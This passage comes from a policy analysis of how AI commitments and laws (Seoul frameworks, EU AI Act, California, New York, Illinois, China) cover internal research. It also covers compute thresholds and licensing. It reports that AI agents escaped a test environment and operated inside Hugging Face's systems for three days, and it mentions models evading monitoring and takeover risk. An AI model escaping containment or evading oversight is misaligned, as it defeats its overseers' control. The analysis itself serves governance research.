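A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it does not prove that a company broke its promise. The companies had mostly not promised to publish proof, and some may have good reasons for keeping security measures secret. Other scores are too generous. The commitment on labelling AI-generated audio and images had the highest average, 92.2%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models received full marks. The study also cannot show whether the companies would have done the same things without White House involvement.

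The results on individual promises are more useful than the average. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them advertise those models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because of their testing agreements. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% is consistent with their other results.

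The simplest test of the Seoul commitments is whether a company published a framework at all. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported shortly after the deadline that most of the original signatories had not done everything they promised. By December 2025 there were 20 signatories, of which 12 had published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published related documents that did not clearly qualify as frameworks.

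*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. This rubric is far more demanding than the one behind the 53% for the White House commitments, so the lower scores don't show that companies had become less careful. It also measures only the companies' documents, not their conduct. A better comparison is with the 54% that a framework would have scored if it had combined the best existing provision on each criterion.

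Many frameworks were vague about the central Seoul promise. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing, or would do so "as appropriate", and their executives usually kept the final decision. This makes a breach very hard to identify. Stelling and colleagues found one apparent breach, xAI's release of its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that its framework had led people to expect. They also found that xAI's draft framework had set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities, and the final framework, published that August, omitted them.

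### Flexible promises and costly ones

Voluntary terms for companies can be agreed quickly, which is also the main advantage of non-binding pledges between governments. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that models had reached outside systems during testing, and by the end of September all three had signed an accord with a clause on that problem. Companies can revise their own rules just as quickly. Anthropic issued four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, between February and May 2026.

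Critics reply that a company can use the same freedom to drop a promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Anthropic's February revision is the most important example. The company had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. The new version removed that language, and with it the implied promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the US government had shown little interest in safety rules, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest security standards on its own. It replaced some commitments with public goals and said it would report its progress on them.

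Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, give a fairly sympathetic account. They note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports, which can cover models deployed internally. The old promise had also been weaker than many people thought, since a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. The promise also gave the company a reason to avoid declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive measures or a pause. Williams and Freund conclude that openly changing a commitment is better than keeping one the company would not follow. Even so, they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

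Under the new policy, Anthropic could report that the risk across the industry was unacceptably high and still proceed. That is hard to reconcile with its promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. But Anthropic sets those thresholds, and the promise gives the governments that received it no power to object.

The critics seem to be right about the promises that matter most for private research. Companies have been fairly good at keeping commitments that require little of them or help sell their products, and the testing agreements have given governments real access. A promise to stop an experiment is different, because the company bears the loss while a competitor may continue. Some legislators have tried to keep the flexibility and add a penalty. Under California's SB 53, a large developer still writes its own safety framework, but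 the state can seek a fine of up to $1 million if the developer violates that framework.

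## Do AI laws cover research that never becomes a product?

California can seek a penalty under SB 53 only if the law covers both the developer and the model. This matters for private research because a company may use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. The main laws on frontier AI come from the European Union, California, New York and Illinois. All four can apply to internal deployment, though less fully than to a public release, and the three American laws do not cover models trained with too little computation.

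### Why the duties usually start at the market

Product-safety law developed around goods such as toys and machinery. A manufacturer designs and tests these goods before selling them, and most of the people at risk are customers. Starting legal duties at the first sale makes sense for such goods because the sale is easy to prove, the regulator has a finished product to examine, and a prototype that stays in the workshop can hurt few outsiders. The EU AI Act takes much of its structure and vocabulary from product-safety law.

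*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that frontier AI is poorly suited to the tradition of regulating products when they reach the market. The model a company keeps for itself can be riskier than the one it sells. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and may let it read private code, change experimental software or start training runs. Some other industries already face earlier controls. US nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants, and drug companies submit trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins.

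### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act treats a general-purpose model separately from the AI system built around it. A company brings a system under the Act by placing it on the market (making it available in the Union for the first time) or by putting it into service, which under Article 3(11) includes supplying it for the company's "own use". For general-purpose models, however, the main scope clause mentions only placing on the market.

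The EU AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service, although the Act still applies to tests in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".

Kwon and Casper read both exemptions narrowly. On their reading, Article 2(8) covers work done before any deployment, so it stops protecting a model once the company's own staff use it as a working tool. Article 2(6) would protect a model that scientists made deceptive in order to study deception, but not one that speeds up the development of commercial models, because that research serves a product.

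The case for bringing the model itself under the Act rests on Recital 97, part of the explanatory preamble. If a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Connecting a model to internal tools and servers would usually be enough to meet this condition. But the recital also excludes a provider's own model when the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could describe automated research as such a process, and the European Commission could reply that the company's next product depends on it. A recital only guides interpretation, so the narrow reading of the exemptions is plausible but far from secure.

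Once a model is within scope, some duties begin before release. Companies can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to assess serious risks "along the entire model lifecycle", and to evaluate a model again when its permissions or the computation used to train or run it pass certain points. But each signatory sets its own risk tiers, and the detailed report on a model is due only when the company places it on the market. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to fine providers of these models began a year later.

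### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The three laws use nearly the same definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers.

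"Deploy" in these laws means making a model available to a third party, so a company that keeps its model to itself never has to publish the transparency report required at release. But the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer's safety framework to cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. The developer must also review its safeguards before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and must normally send the state a summary of its internal risk assessments every three months. Kwon and Casper found nearly identical provisions in California's law, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the same quarterly duty in Illinois.

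Neither California nor New York defines "extensively". A model that hundreds of engineers use every day would surely qualify, but one that a small team tries out for a week might not. In cases between these, the company is the first to judge whether the use is extensive.

New York and Illinois also impose a duty at the development stage. In New York, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate first passed, contains the same rule, effective January 2027. The statement mainly contains ownership and contact details, so filing one is more like registering a business than getting a licence for an experiment.

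New York's law exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, but California's does not, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Illinois Senate's version also lacks this exemption. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, though a few engineers in a Manhattan office might satisfy that condition. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this limit could help the law survive a challenge over interstate commerce.

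MultiState also points out that New York's final text dropped its coverage of distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model at lower cost. A company could train one expensive model, distil it, and give its researchers the cheaper model, which would fall outside the law unless its own training passed 10^26 operations.

### The gaps that Kwon and Casper found

Kwon and Casper of MIT compared four frameworks as they stood in January 2026: the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice, SB 53, the RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill. For each, they examined whether internal deployment triggers a duty, when the company must repeat its assessment, and how a regulator would find out about the model. Because the comparison is based on a close reading of legal texts, it can show what a company could lawfully avoid but not whether any company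 has done so.

They found the scope unclear in all four frameworks, most oddly in the Senate bill. The bill would require developers to give the government code, training data and model weights on request, but its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. A company that used its model only internally could ignore a request without triggering the ban. Later law has done little to close this gap. The Illinois Senate's version repeats the phrase about extensive internal use without defining it.

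Another gap arises because models change between scheduled assessments. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then spends February fine-tuning it daily and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be much more capable, though no single change met the company's own definition of a substantial modification. California and New York rely on quarterly summaries to cover such changes. The EU code ties new assessments to changes in the model, but the provider judges whether a change is material. Illinois also uses a quarterly schedule, so it does little to narrow this gap.

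Regulators also lack information about internal models, which don't attract the user complaints, outside research and scrutiny from competitors that released models do. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which an agency can demand records only from a company the law covers, but needs those records to know whether the law covers it. This is somewhat overstated for the largest companies, since a business with $500 million in revenue is not hard to find. But the agency would still not know which models the company was running or what they could do.

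Later laws have narrowed this gap the most. Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor examines the company's compliance with the Act and its internal controls, including those for internal use. In September 2026, California's governor signed two bills that created a state framework for independent AI auditing, according to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*. But a framework for auditors doesn't necessarily require developers to hire one, and an auditor who checks compliance with a statute has no reason to examine a model the statute doesn't cover.

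### One model under four laws

Suppose a US company with more than $500 million in revenue trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations. The company uses the model only internally, to automate AI research, and takes no public money. The table shows how each law would treat this model and a similar one trained with 2 × 10^26 operations.

| Law | Applies from | Model with 6 × 10^25 operations | Model with 2 × 10^26 operations |
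|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2, 2025, for general-purpose models | Outside if used only in the United States; arguable if staff in the EU use it | The same |
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Outside | Internal-use duties apply |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Outside | Internal-use duties apply if the company develops or operates the model partly in New York |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | Outside | Internal-use duties and audits apply |

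In the three states, the smaller model is not a frontier model. If it is the largest model the company has trained, the company is not a frontier developer either, whatever its revenue. If the company has also trained a larger model, it counts as a large frontier developer, but its statutory framework has to cover only its frontier models, so it could leave out the smaller one.

More training could change this result. The states' totals include the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Slightly more than 4 × 10^25 further training operations would bring the model within all three laws. Running the model to do research does not count, even if the company uses far more computation for that than for training.

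Only the EU Act has a threshold low enough to include this model, but it is also the law least likely to apply to the company. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations, and this model used six times as many. But a company that keeps the model and its outputs in the United States has neither placed anything on the EU market nor put anything into service there. If the company let researchers in a Paris office use the model, the dispute over Recital 97 would become relevant.

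None of these results depends on who paid for the research. If the model were larger, the company would have to write and follow its own framework and report on internal risks, but none of the four laws would require it to seek approval for the experiment.

### Where should a compute threshold be?

The operations in a compute threshold are the additions, multiplications and similar steps that a computer performs during training. A common estimate of the total for a standard language model is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens (pieces of text). A model with 500 billion weights and 20 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10^25 operations, the amount in the example.

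Legislators like this measure because a company can calculate it before training begins. It also spares most universities and small firms, which cannot afford training runs that large. Legislators used it as an indirect measure of danger, assuming that the most capable models would also use the most computation.

Figures from Anthropic have weakened that assumption. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Many used far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of the models below that threshold advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

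Under the American definitions, most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models. There may be a larger one that qualifies, so Anthropic may well remain a large frontier developer. But SB 53 would not require a transparency report for the smaller models even if the company released them. None of Kwon and Casper's three gaps concerns this problem, which may be bigger in practice because none of the duties they analysed applies to a model below the threshold.

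McCandlish also said that the threshold had left an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation. In July 2026, according to AI Central, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and operated inside Hugging Face's systems for three days. McCandlish's claim is weaker evidence than Anthropic's figures on its own models, since McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic does not know how much computation other developers use. The incident may also have fallen outside regulation for other reasons. New York's definition of a critical safety incident, for example, covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, although some deception by a model also qualifies.

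Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. A state law that adopted the lower threshold would cover the model in the worked example, though perhaps not for long. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, they would offset the tenfold reduction in about two years. At a factor of six, they would offset it in about 15 months.

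In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits using pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and lower is better. Kaplan replied that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 scored higher, at 149.

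Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with other checks, including measurements of how much AI is speeding up research and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. Kaplan also suggests a delay before a company uses a new frontier model internally to develop its successor. The company in the example could then train its model but would have to wait before using it for that purpose.

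### Regulating the company instead of the model

Some duties in these laws apply to each model, such as publishing a transparency report before its release. Others apply to the developer, such as filing a disclosure statement or hiring an auditor. Even these depend on a model, because a company becomes a frontier developer only when it begins to train one above the threshold. The revenue test then determines which frontier developers have the heavier duties.

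Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, proposed selecting companies by a feature of the business, such as how much they spend on AI research and development, and then regulating how they manage risk across all their work. Good security and careful oversight of internal agents depend on the whole company, so it makes little sense to impose them one model at a time. A company also could not avoid the law by training several models just below a limit. Accountants already measure spending, and a spending test does not become obsolete each time researchers find a cheaper way to train.

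A law that applied only to companies above a certain size would miss a small developer that produced a dangerous model cheaply. It would also cover much harmless research at large firms unless it specified which activities it covered. Revenue is a particularly poor measure of size for private research, since a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing may have almost none. Spending is a better measure, but the regulator has to see the laboratory's accounts.

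The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, is a bill before the US Congress. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes it as a federal version of the California and New York laws, including their reporting on internal use. Its full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending. The bill would also permanently override the state laws, so if its scope is too narrow, it could cover less research than they do.

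Kwon and Casper discuss a third option, which is to base legal duties on how a company uses a model. The law might apply when a company relies on a model for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. These criteria reflect the risk of automated AI research much better than a count of training operations, but the regulator would have to trust the company's account of how it uses the model. They also mention a limit on the total computation a company uses to run a model. That would be easier to verify, though a harmless model with many users could exceed it.

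### Should research be exempt?

One argument for exempting research is that safety researchers sometimes have to build a deceptive or badly behaved model to learn how to detect one, and rules written for products could discourage them. Kwon and Casper warn that regulating too much internal work could also burden ordinary experiments. Universities have a good claim to an exemption because compliance is expensive. They also train few of the leading models, so New York's exemption for them probably covers very little frontier research at present.

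A narrower exemption in New York's law helps outside testing. Giving a model to a third party does not count as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Without the exemption, a company that sent an unreleased model to independent testers might have to publish its transparency report early, and some companies would not send it.

Exempting research is difficult because the company usually decides what to call research. An AI system that writes code for the next model is doing both research and the company's daily work, so a broad exemption would cover the use that worries Kwon and Casper most. Tests can also harm outsiders. The July incident happened during an evaluation for which OpenAI had deliberately switched off safety systems, according to AI Central, and one of the models involved was unreleased.

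This evidence favours exemptions based on how well a company contains an experiment, rather than a general exemption for anything called research. The EU Act partly does this by keeping real-world tests within its scope. But if a model escapes from a test that was meant to be sealed, the company could argue that Article 2(8) exempted the work until the escape.

In an essay of November 30, 2026, described in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal rule that would apply earlier. It would require companies to assess risks before each new training run and again before internal use. Companies could still do the research, but they could no longer avoid the assessment by keeping the model off the market.

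## Can a government forbid a private experiment?

A government can usually forbid a private experiment if the legislature has given it the power. The assessments Amodei proposed would leave a company free to continue its research, but in other fields governments already ban some experiments and require a licence for others, even when the laboratory funds the work itself. No agency in the United States or the European Union yet licenses the training of AI models.

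### Conduct and speech

Lawyers treat an experiment, such as growing a virus, as conduct, and a paper explaining how to do it as speech. US courts rarely accept an order that stops publication in advance, known as a prior restraint, but a government needs much less justification to stop the experiment itself. The US Supreme Court has never recognised a constitutional right to perform experiments, and it usually accepts limits on business activity if they are rationally connected to a legitimate public aim. This difference makes sense because an escaped virus can directly kill people near the laboratory, whoever funded the work, while a paper normally does harm only if somebody acts on it.

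Software is harder to classify because people can read code and computers can run it. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of possible US restrictions, Mark and Scher (2025) expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms but probably not model weights. They find that courts have often upheld rules aimed at what software does. In 2000, for example, an appeals court let a regulator require the sellers of an automatic trading program to register. The court did not treat the program's signals as protected speech because customers were supposed to follow them mechanically.

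A training run on thousands of chips looks much more like industrial conduct than speech. A company could still object that a government can silence a speaker by restricting the tools of speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used. But that tax singled out the press, and a rule based on the danger of cyberattacks would not.

Mandatory safety tests are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because a language model's output is mostly text. A rule that a model must refuse to explain how to make a biological weapon restricts text on a particular subject. Mark and Scher reply that the rule's purpose is to prevent dangerous conduct, but they accept that a court might apply strict scrutiny, which requires a rule to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. They think the government could meet that standard, and cite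 *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups even in peaceful methods, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

### Laboratories that already need permission

Three existing regimes show how a government can control experiments directly. All of them apply to private laboratories regardless of who funds the work.

| Regime | Who must apply | What the regulator checks | Main penalties |
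|---|---|---|---|
| US rules on dangerous pathogens and toxins ("select agents") | Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer an agent on the federal list, such as Ebola virus | Containment, security and emergency plans; the FBI also checks everyone with access | Civil fines of up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation, before adjustment for inflation; up to five years in prison for unregistered possession |
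| US nuclear licensing | Anyone who wants to build or operate a reactor, including one for research | Design, site, safety and security, usually once before construction and again before operation | Daily civil fines; up to ten years in prison for wilfully operating without a licence, or life if the offender meant to injure the United States |
| UK embryo research | Anyone who wants to create, keep or use a human embryo for research | The purpose, the need to use embryos, the donors' consent and the premises | Up to two years in prison for working without a licence; up to ten for keeping an embryo beyond the legal limit |

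Congress created the current select agent rules in 2002, after letters containing anthrax killed five people. Registered laboratories need separate approval for certain experiments, such as making a listed agent resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. In 2007 federal officials suspended work with listed agents at Texas A&M University, which had failed to report an infection, and the university later paid $1 million. But the rules cover only listed agents, so a company that uses its own money to make an unlisted virus more transmissible may not need to register.

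Nuclear law is more favourable to research than many people assume. Congress told the regulator to regulate research reactors only as much as safety and security require, so that scientists could carry out "widespread and diverse" research. Permission still takes time. Abilene Christian University, a private university in Texas, applied to build a small research reactor in August 2022 and received a construction permit in September 2024. Reactors must also have safety features installed before they operate. Mark and Scher see this as a useful precedent and suggest that AI developers might similarly have to isolate a model from the internet.

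The UK law has the clearest limit. No licence can allow a laboratory to keep an embryo after 14 days or after the primitive streak (an early sign of the body's layout) appears, whichever comes first. A committee proposed the limit in 1984 and Parliament adopted it in 1990, decades before anyone could grow a human embryo for nearly that long. Scientists and inspectors can both easily tell when 14 days have passed, and an embryo research project can get a licence if it stays within the limit. In 2016, for example, the regulator allowed the Francis Crick Institute, a charity, to edit genes in embryos.

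But even this limit is becoming outdated. In November 2024 the regulator proposed extending it to 28 days, though only Parliament can make that change. Researchers can also now build embryo-like structures from stem cells, which the Act doesn't cover.

### What an American AI licence would require

Mark and Scher ask whether what they call approval regulation would survive in court. Under this policy, a developer would have to demonstrate safety and get the government's permission before training a model, publishing its weights or offering access through an interface. Mark and Scher do not say that the policy should take priority over others.

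A federal agency has only the authority Congress gives it. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act did not clearly authorise the EPA to push electricity production from coal towards other sources. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to an AI licence. They conclude that no agency now has the authority to require one and that Congress must pass a new law. The law wouldn't have to list every measure, but it would have to clearly give the agency the power to license AI.

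The agency would then have to write the rules and justify any capability limit it chose. Courts can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict its evidence. The procedure is also slow. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for White House review of a draft, 30 to 60 days for public comment, and up to 90 days for review of the final rule. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting drafting, and public comment on a complex rule can take 180 days by itself.

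A licensing agency would also need approval for the forms it sends to companies. Mark and Scher estimate that this takes up to 208 days, although the stages they list add up to 268 days. An agency can do some of this work while it writes the rule. Even so, the rule might describe last year's training methods by the time it took effect.

Agencies can skip public comment for "good cause", but courts interpret this exception narrowly. In 2004 an appeals court accepted it for aviation security rules adopted after the September 11 attacks. In 2022 a district court rejected it for a federal mask requirement during the pandemic. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt an AI agency from several of these procedures. The exemption would let the agency act faster, but outside scientists would lose a chance to point out a badly chosen threshold.

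The last obstacle is due process, which Mark and Scher consider minor. They discuss the Fourteenth Amendment, which applies to states, but the Fifth Amendment places a similar limit on the federal government. Broadly, the government must give a company notice, reasons and a chance to respond before taking away something the company is entitled to. In an emergency the hearing can come afterwards, as the Supreme Court accepted in 1908 when Chicago wanted to destroy food it considered rotten. Mark and Scher recommend that the law specify when a developer's entitlement begins. A company halfway through an approved training run would have a much stronger claim than one that had only applied for approval.

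The argument is persuasive on government authority, since the existing statutes were not written to restrict private AI experiments. It is less certain on speech, because the Supreme Court has not decided whether software or model output counts as speech.

### Scientific freedom in Europe

European law protects research more explicitly. Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint". But Article 52 allows limits if they have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and are proportionate to a genuine public aim. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice found that Hungary had breached Article 13 with a law that drove Central European University, a private institution, to move most of its teaching abroad. That case concerned a university's right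 to operate, so it is only indirect evidence of how the court would treat a ban on a dangerous experiment.

Article 5(3) of Germany's Basic Law guarantees freedom of research and gives parliament no general power to restrict it. The Federal Constitutional Court therefore accepts restrictions only when they protect another constitutional value, such as life or health. Since 1973 the court has defined science as any serious, planned attempt to find the truth. This definition can include work in a company's laboratory, though it fits routine product development less well.

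Two German cases show how courts can strike the balance. In 2010 the Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops, including a public register of sites and extensive liability for contamination, even though the rules also affected research. The court reasoned that parliament had a special duty of care because the long-term effects were unsettled. In 2012 an administrative court of appeal ruled for the neuroscientist Andreas Kreiter against the city of Bremen, which had refused to renew permission for his brain experiments on macaques. The ruling stood, even though animal welfare had been in the constitution since 2002.

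A country can also protect science strongly and still ban some research completely. In Germany, using a human embryo for research that does not serve the embryo's preservation is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison, while the United Kingdom licenses such work. For AI, the decision on crops is probably the most useful precedent, because it let parliament act before anyone had proved harm. Under this approach, a licence requirement for the riskiest training runs would have a good chance of being upheld. A ban on all large-scale training would be harder to defend, because it would also stop research for which a milder rule might be enough.

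### China's ethics review

China already requires some companies to get approval before they begin AI research. The current rules are trial measures that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies issued in March 2026 and made public in early April. They build on general rules from 2023, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*. The main duties in the new measures are mandatory, although Xinhua's English report, *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), calls the measures a "guideline".

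According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, China's ethics review measures cover AI research and development in the country that may create ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies that do such work must set up an ethics committee, though a company without a suitable committee can use an outside service centre instead. A project leader must submit the research plan, including its funding, algorithms and data sources, with a risk assessment and an emergency plan.

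At least five committee members must attend a normal review. They consider fairness, privacy, transparency and whether people can control the system. They normally have 30 days to decide. The English translation lists "approval after modification" as a possible decision, but in the Chinese text, reprinted by the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, the committee reviews the project again after modification. The committee must also check approved projects, generally at least once a year, and can suspend or end them.

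Three kinds of project need a second review by outside experts:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or health

The project must first pass the internal review. Provincial authorities then organise the expert review for most private companies, while companies owned by the central government apply to the relevant ministry, as China Electronics News explains. The experts have 30 days to respond. The company's own committee formally makes the final decision but must base it on the experts' opinion.

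A language model that reaches the public could easily fall into the second category. But Article 26 lets a company skip the expert review if another approval or registration procedure, such as the one for generative AI services, already covers ethics. A model for internal research might not go through any such procedure. The list does not include automated AI research or the risk of a model escaping from a test, so the state would have to fit such an experiment into the third category or add a new one. The measures refer to other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data, for penalties.

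The government is still working out how to apply the rules. In May 2026 it began a pilot programme in provinces with national AI zones to "explore practical approaches", according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Geopolitechs compares the system to the regulation of medical research, and the comparison fits the procedure on paper. But a company usually reviews its own project and has a commercial reason to approve it.

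### The 2026 proposals to slow AI research

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The number later passed 1,300. The signatories warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond human understanding or control, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing (quoted in Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), but did not ask it to forbid any experiment.

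The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, found the word "pacing" too vague and proposed a more precise definition. The government would identify the kinds of automated AI research that could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, developing applications, making models safer or helping society resist attacks.

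The think tank gives no values for its thresholds. It wants CAISI, the federal testing body, to develop them with companies and outside experts as part of its guidelines. It does not think automation currently justifies using such a plan, and it does not ask companies to commit to one. The proposal is therefore mostly preparation for a decision the government might have to make quickly.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offers numbers in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It presents four tentative options:

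- A temporary pause on improving frontier models. Companies could have to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose results the company publishes. This would leave 5% for other work.
- An age limit on the models that help with AI research. A company might have to wait nine months after training a model before using it for this purpose.
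- A limit on risk, as estimated by outside assessors. One example allows each company a 1% chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover.

The last figure is very high. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, the combined chance would reach 40% after about 17 months. The group acknowledges that the figure is enormous by aviation standards, but it comes from an illustration in which imaginary assessors put the risk without any limit at 75%.

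Amodei's November essay also proposes a waiting period in which a much more capable model could not help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Regulators could also block training, internal use or release if a model's abilities had passed a threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei would leave these thresholds to a qualified agency too. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to impose.

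Several bills in Congress would give the government more direct power. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions created an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Mother Jones' *The threat of human extinction will get Congress to act on AI* (2026) instead describes this as a power to shut down the use of models. A power over use alone might not stop a training run.

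The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to limit or disable a model. Violating an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and permanently ban the development of superintelligence.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, at the other extreme, would have CAISI measure how well AI systems can do AI research. Companies could refuse to take part in the testing, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*.

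### What counts as a dangerous AI experiment?

The older licensing regimes can rely on physical things that an inspector can identify, such as a listed virus, a reactor or a 15-day-old embryo. AI experiments have no equivalent. Suppose a company trains a model to find security flaws in software. The company could sell the model to banks as a defence, attackers could use it to break into those banks, and safety researchers could study how it behaves. The chips and most of the code would be the same in each case.

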